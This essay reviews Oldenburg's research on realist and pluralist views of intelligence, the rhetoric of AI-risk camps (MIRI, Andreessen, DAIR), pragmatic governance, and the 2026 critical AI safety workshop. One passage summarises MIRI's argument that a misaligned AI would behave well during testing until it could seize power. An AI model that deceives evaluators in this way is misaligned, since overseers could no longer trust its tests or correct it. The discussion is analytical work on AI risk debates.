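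The admission is serious, but it comes from the definition more than from pluralism. A pluralist could call behaviour intelligent only if an agent learns it and adapts it to new situations, and still deny that all such behaviour fits on one scale. "Athletic", for example, applies to both sprinters and gymnasts without ranking them, and it doesn't apply to everybody. But the stricter definition creates a difficulty for the pluralist, since it requires something that all intelligent systems share, and a realist would want to measure exactly that. The proposed substitutes also involve comparisons. If scientists can say that one agent is more innovative than another, the pluralist can reject only an overall ranking.

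*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and proposes that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. Dhar is the lead author of this companion paper, which Oldenburg lists as under review with the title "Measure Generality, Not Intelligence". The paper describes three hypothetical engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average performance across all three sports. The second tests only on handball and badminton, and ends up with a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" that no finite description can capture. The paper concludes that evaluators should keep the first engineer's goal, generality, without assuming a fixed set of tasks or a single underlying capacity.

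Evaluators can measure breadth without believing in a hidden capacity, but an average over tasks still depends on which tasks they include and how often, so the weighting problem returns. The companion paper cites Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the generality it favours, whereas the other paper treats the definition as a model of realism. Dhar and colleagues recognise that averages can mislead and add a measure of how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it scores about 3.5 for generality, while a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. Evaluators would therefore need a separate measure of how much a model can do.

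### Benchmarks and scaling

Realists favour benchmarks that combine many abilities into one score. Oldenburg and colleagues give BIG-Bench and ARC-AGI as examples. Pluralists prefer separate tests, such as FANToM for reasoning about other people's beliefs and NormAd for adapting to cultural norms.

The choice matters to anyone choosing a model. Suppose one model ranks second overall but usually guesses when it does not know a fact, while a lower-ranked model usually admits that it does not know. The overall ranking would be of little use to a hospital that needs a system to admit ignorance. But this would not refute realism, because a realist can regard guessing as a habit acquired in training that has little to do with underlying ability.

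The paper's discussion of scaling laws is more dated. These laws describe how a model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its size and training data grow. Realists read the curves as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see models getting better at the tests people have chosen for them. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who in 2023 saw early signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warned against mistaking narrow successes for first steps towards it. They present these views as two readings of the same data, but Mitchell was writing in 2021, before GPT-4 existed.

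The dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, is a better example. If a task requires five correct digits, a model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, this rises to 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent to 77 per cent. Steady improvement can therefore look like a leap if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Researchers can check this by scoring the same answers differently, so in this case the disagreement is partly empirical.

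The two sides also made different predictions about failures. Bubeck and colleagues thought more engineering could supply what GPT-4 lacked, such as long-term planning. Pluralists pointed to studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models struggled with physical common sense and other people's beliefs, and took these failures as signs of a basic mismatch with human thinking. Models have become much more capable since then, which fits the realists' prediction better but does not settle whether one capacity explains the improvement.

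### Risk, regulation and the norm study

According to the paper, realists worry mainly about a superintelligent system that surpasses people at almost everything and pursues its own goals, and they look for alignment methods that work everywhere. Pluralists worry more about harms in particular areas, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and they look for a solution to each. Oldenburg and colleagues note that some researchers take both kinds of risk seriously.

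A pluralist about intelligence can be as worried about powerful AI as a realist. A system that was better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if these were three unrelated abilities with no common scale, and the pluralist's list of useful properties includes danger to other agents. Realism matters for prediction, because if one capacity lies behind all abilities, progress in mathematics is a warning about progress in hacking. If the abilities are separate, evaluators need evidence about each, and a pluralist has to make the case for worry one ability at a time.

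Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with regulation based on a model's general capabilities, including licences and international standards. They associate pluralism with rules for particular uses and give the EU AI Act as an example, citing an analysis of the 2021 draft. The version adopted in 2024 combines the two approaches, because it also contains rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones.

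They list the 2024 norm study by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan among context-specific approaches to alignment. The label fits what the simulated agents learn, since each learns the rules of the group around it and would need to learn different rules in another group. The learning method is less obviously pluralist, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used the same Bayesian update for rules about property, cleaning and payment. A realist could cite the update as a general procedure that works in many settings.

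## Research on the AI safety field itself (2025 to 2026)

People may disagree about AI risk because they have rival conceptions of intelligence, or because different groups expect AI to bring different futures. Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, who works on government and AI at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, examine the second possibility in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AI ethics conference held in Madrid in October 2025.

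### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev take their main concept from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how science and society influence each other. A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held vision of a desirable future reached through science and technology. Jasanoff adds that such visions are "institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed", so a government's national AI strategy might qualify. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, whom Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all portray AI as inevitable. Governments then invest on that basis, and the need for returns makes the vision harder to abandon.

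Oldenburg and Papyshev divide the debate on AI risk into three camps and read one text from each. The text from the existential-risk camp is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established non-profit that now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. The text from the accelerationists, who want faster development and little regulation, is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third text is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers focus on present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias.

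They ask the same questions of each text, such as who wins and loses in the future it describes and whether people can still change course. The table summarizes their reading.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival, if governments stop superintelligence in time | Ever-growing intelligence, energy and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
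| Present social order | Labs and researchers do not take the danger seriously | Builders and markets create progress, and regulators obstruct it | Elites and markets decide what gets built |
| Science and technology | Beyond human control once AI does the research | The answer to every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| Human agency | Governments agree on a worldwide halt | Entrepreneurs act freely | Communities organise and take a share of power |

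Their main finding comes from the last row, where they argue that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt that camp's own remedy. For MIRI, the fixed outcome is extinction. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but recognises only one way to reach prosperity and regards every departure from it as a mistake. DAIR's researchers expect AI to deepen existing inequalities unless grassroots movements intervene. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the shared pattern "critical juncture logic" because in each case the outcome depends on one radical intervention.

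### Warnings and determinism

Oldenburg and Papyshev studied only three texts, and they describe their study as a snapshot. Their choice of manifestos is a bigger problem than the small sample. People write manifestos to get others to act, so a manifesto will nearly always describe a bad default outcome and a remedy. Technical papers or policy briefs from the same camps might have shown much less of this logic.

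Probably no single text can represent the existential-risk camp either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose that camp, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "no single text" unifies it. MIRI is at the camp's pessimistic end, but its own document quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 per cent over 20 years and on another occasion at more than 50 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten does not regard it as inevitable.

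Even MIRI's position is not obviously deterministic. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. The central claim of MIRI's *The Problem* is conditional: "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The heading above it begins "Catastrophe can be averted". MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent, but only if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments impose a ban, and that the risk is 90 per cent without one and 5 per cent with one. The overall risk is then 47.5 per cent, and nearly all of it depends on a decision that people have yet to make.

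Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action. Their more defensible complaint is that MIRI leaves governments only one acceptable choice. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare several courses, including light regulation much like today's and a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. They judge every course except a halt, backed by an "off switch", to be unacceptably risky. That conclusion is narrow, but they argue for it, and a critic would have to show that one of the rejected courses is safe enough.

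The charge also fits the off switch poorly, because governments that built one would have more options than they have now, although MIRI clearly hopes they would use it. MIRI wants governments to track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut it down. It adds that the same system would help with smaller incidents, such as bots spreading large amounts of misinformation during a health emergency.

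The case against the critical scholars is even weaker. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that some of them see AI's harms as so deeply embedded that governance is futile. But in the same paragraph they call this camp pro-regulation and credit it with influencing the EU AI Act, and people who thought regulation was futile would have little reason to ask for it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then argue that deterministic thinking has already entered government policy. Their examples include the EU AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and the 2023 American executive order, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed oversight. Here the meaning of "determinism" has shifted from the belief that the future is fixed to the belief that officials can identify risks beforehand. A fire code also identifies risks beforehand, but it doesn't imply that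 the building will burn. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether the camps' ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they suggest interviews to find out. Until someone does that research, the similarity between the camps' ideas and these policies doesn't show that one influenced the other.

### Pragmatic governance and the second try

As an alternative, they propose pragmatic governance, based on the "sociotechnical pragmatism" of David Watson, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi. Pragmatist philosophers judge ideas by their practical consequences. For AI, this means governments would record the harms and benefits of systems already in use, try out rules in small pilots, and revise them as results come in. Members of the public would help decide which effects matter.

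The proposal is most useful on redress. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that most policy tools aim to prevent harm, while procedures for complaints and compensation are underdeveloped. They cite evidence that victims of AI incidents seldom receive compensation, and that those who do usually get it under other laws, such as those on intellectual property. Better procedures would help people who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system, whichever camp is right about superintelligence.

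They also answer several objections. One is that a government guided only by results might tolerate a discriminatory system because it was efficient. They reply that public deliberation would supply the missing principles, and point to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which combines a fundamental right to privacy with practical tools such as the duty to report data breaches. Another objection is that endless experiments would paralyse governments. They cite South Korea as a counterexample, because it quickly introduced mass testing and contact tracing for Covid-19 and kept adjusting both. The example is a good one, but South Korea had already learned from a smaller outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, and had prepared for the next one.

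The hardest objection is that a catastrophe may allow no second try, and it depends on whether AI will offer such a rehearsal. MIRI's researchers argue that a capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well until it had a real opportunity to seize power. They conclude that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it would act once it had that opportunity, when a mistake could be final. They compare such tests to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, to find out whether he would abuse real power.

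Oldenburg and Papyshev reply with an analogy to nuclear safety. The US nuclear regulator revised its rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and it also models accidents that have not happened. They suggest that most AI failures today are similarly visible and correctable, so society can improve its oversight before systems become truly dangerous. This resembles what *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that the analogy has a weakness, because the world carried on after nuclear accidents, whereas MIRI describes an AI catastrophe as final. They explicitly leave open whether the analogy holds.

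The nuclear example arguably helps the other side more. A nuclear regulator does not wait for observed harm, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence. It can also calculate the odds of an accident it has never seen. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and an independent backup also fails once in 100, both will fail once in 10,000. MIRI's researchers say nobody has a comparable theory connecting an AI's behaviour in training with its behaviour once it is powerful. Oldenburg and Papyshev allow for foresight and would treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate. They don't say how much evidence a government should require before it acts on one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

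### The 2026 seminar and workshop

On 28 April 2026 Oldenburg presented her doctoral research at a work-in-progress seminar in Copenhagen. The Center for Philosophy of AI's announcement, *Dismantling AI Safety: Power, Intelligence, and Gender* (2026), described her subject as the "ideologies" of AI safety and existential risk. She drew on three papers. The first two, on sociotechnical imaginaries and on assumptions about intelligence, correspond to her 2025 publications. The third was about "gendered epistemologies" in the AI safety literature, which suggests a study of how ideas about gender affect what the field counts as knowledge and whom it treats as an authority. Her publication list in May 2026 included no such paper. The respondents were Irina Shklovski of the University of Copenhagen and David Berry of the University of Sussex.

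Her latest known activity is the 1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety, scheduled for 1 and 2 October 2026 at the same centre. She organised it with Nina Rajcic, Anders Søgaard, Bokar N'Diaye and Filippos Stamatiou. According to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026), Søgaard applied for the DKK 66,000 grant (a little under €9,000) that paid for it.

The five organisers set out their criticisms of the AI safety field in a call for papers, PhilEvents' *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026). They say that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, vary significantly, and that experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differ so much "as to be meaningless". They also say that the field's formal methods for studying agency and deception rest on narrow philosophical assumptions that may fail in real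 situations, and that its researchers still routinely publish without peer review.

The organisers also object to the field's funding and social make-up. Some of the world's largest donors and technology companies back it, and safety centres spend large sums on lobbying. The organisers place the field in an "Ivy League-educated, white, male, Western culture" and ask which problems such a group is likely to work on, and whose. They mention accusations of eugenics, classist thinking and hypercapitalism without naming the accusers or giving evidence. That is normal in a call for papers, which invites research, but these points are best read as questions the organisers want answered. Oldenburg has held one of the field's fellowships and so knows part of it first-hand.

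The programme for the Center for Philosophy of AI's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* (2026) lists 17 talks and three keynotes. The first keynote speaker listed is Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, lead author of a 2023 study of AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs. The journalist Adam Becker was to speak on "the rhetoric of inevitability", a topic close to the theme of Oldenburg and Papyshev's paper. The third keynote speaker was Mollie Gleiberman.

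Several talks were about the field as a community. Luca Neuperti of Edinburgh had analysed how people write about AI on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers post, and Santtu Räisänen of Aarhus had a talk called "Gatecrashers and Suspicions at the AI Safety Conference". Other talks covered risks that the speakers consider neglected, such as deskilling and addiction in the talk by Ilias Chalkidis of Copenhagen. Rajcic's title, "Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder", bears directly on MIRI's argument, which depends on superintelligent systems pursuing goals. Asher Kessler of Manchester also discussed the limits of critical AI safety. None of the 17 presenters was listed under an AI company or a safety organisation, so the people being criticised had no formal place on the programme.

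### Replies from AI safety researchers

Those people have answered some of the criticisms elsewhere. Their usual defence on peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers across machine learning post their papers online before review, and overworked reviewers increasingly delegate reviewing to ChatGPT. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has collected less flattering reasons from colleagues outside universities. Some said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper.

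Speed is a good reason to rush out a test of a model that will soon be obsolete, but a poor reason to skip review of arguments like MIRI's, which its researchers have been developing for two decades. Some alignment researchers evidently agree. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced plans in early 2026 for a peer-reviewed journal whose first priority would be foundational and theoretical work. They intend to pay reviewers, who would also write a short guide to each accepted paper and its caveats, and they hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. The advisory board includes Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence Oldenburg uses as her example of realism.

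Peer review may not solve the problem, though. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk and found bold claims that often lacked support. Their result backs the organisers' complaint about the quality of the arguments, but reviewers had accepted those arguments.

The two sides are closer on methods than the call suggests. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards was the common theme of a July meeting of nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would disclose their methods, invite others to attack their results and regularly audit their own uncertainty.

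Estimates of the probability of doom differ partly because they answer different questions. Hinton's 10 per cent covers 20 years, while MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent assumes that governments do little, so the two should not be averaged. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) divides the case for doom into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person who gives each premise 80 per cent arrives at a 64 per cent chance of destruction, while someone who gives the first 40 per cent and the second 20 per cent arrives at 8 per cent. Dividing the case this way lets them argue about each premise separately.

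This addresses the word "meaningless" better than the underlying worry, because the inputs are still personal judgements, and splitting them up does not turn them into measurements. A government can learn from a range of a few per cent to over 90 that informed people cannot rule out a disaster, but it cannot learn how much economic growth or freedom of research to give up to prevent one.

MIRI doesn't fit well with the organisers' picture of a movement entangled with Silicon Valley capital, because it wants a worldwide ban on what the leading AI companies are trying to build and says their work on alignment often looks like "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". Yoshua Bengio, who is also prominent in warning of existential risk, argues in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, as critics of the field often do, that people pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to entrench monopolies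 and how politicians could use it to hold on to power.

This description fits the companies better. According to the publication Transformer, their leaders warn of catastrophe and then present their own firm as the responsible one that must develop the technology first. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides, so warning about AI evidently doesn't always help a company's business.

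The point about social make-up still stands. A narrow group may be the first to notice a real danger to everyone and still be a poor judge of which dangers deserve funding. The field's money also comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It supports training programmes, university researchers and non-profits. It is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, which reported the figure and warned that such close ties can let groupthink be mistaken for truth.
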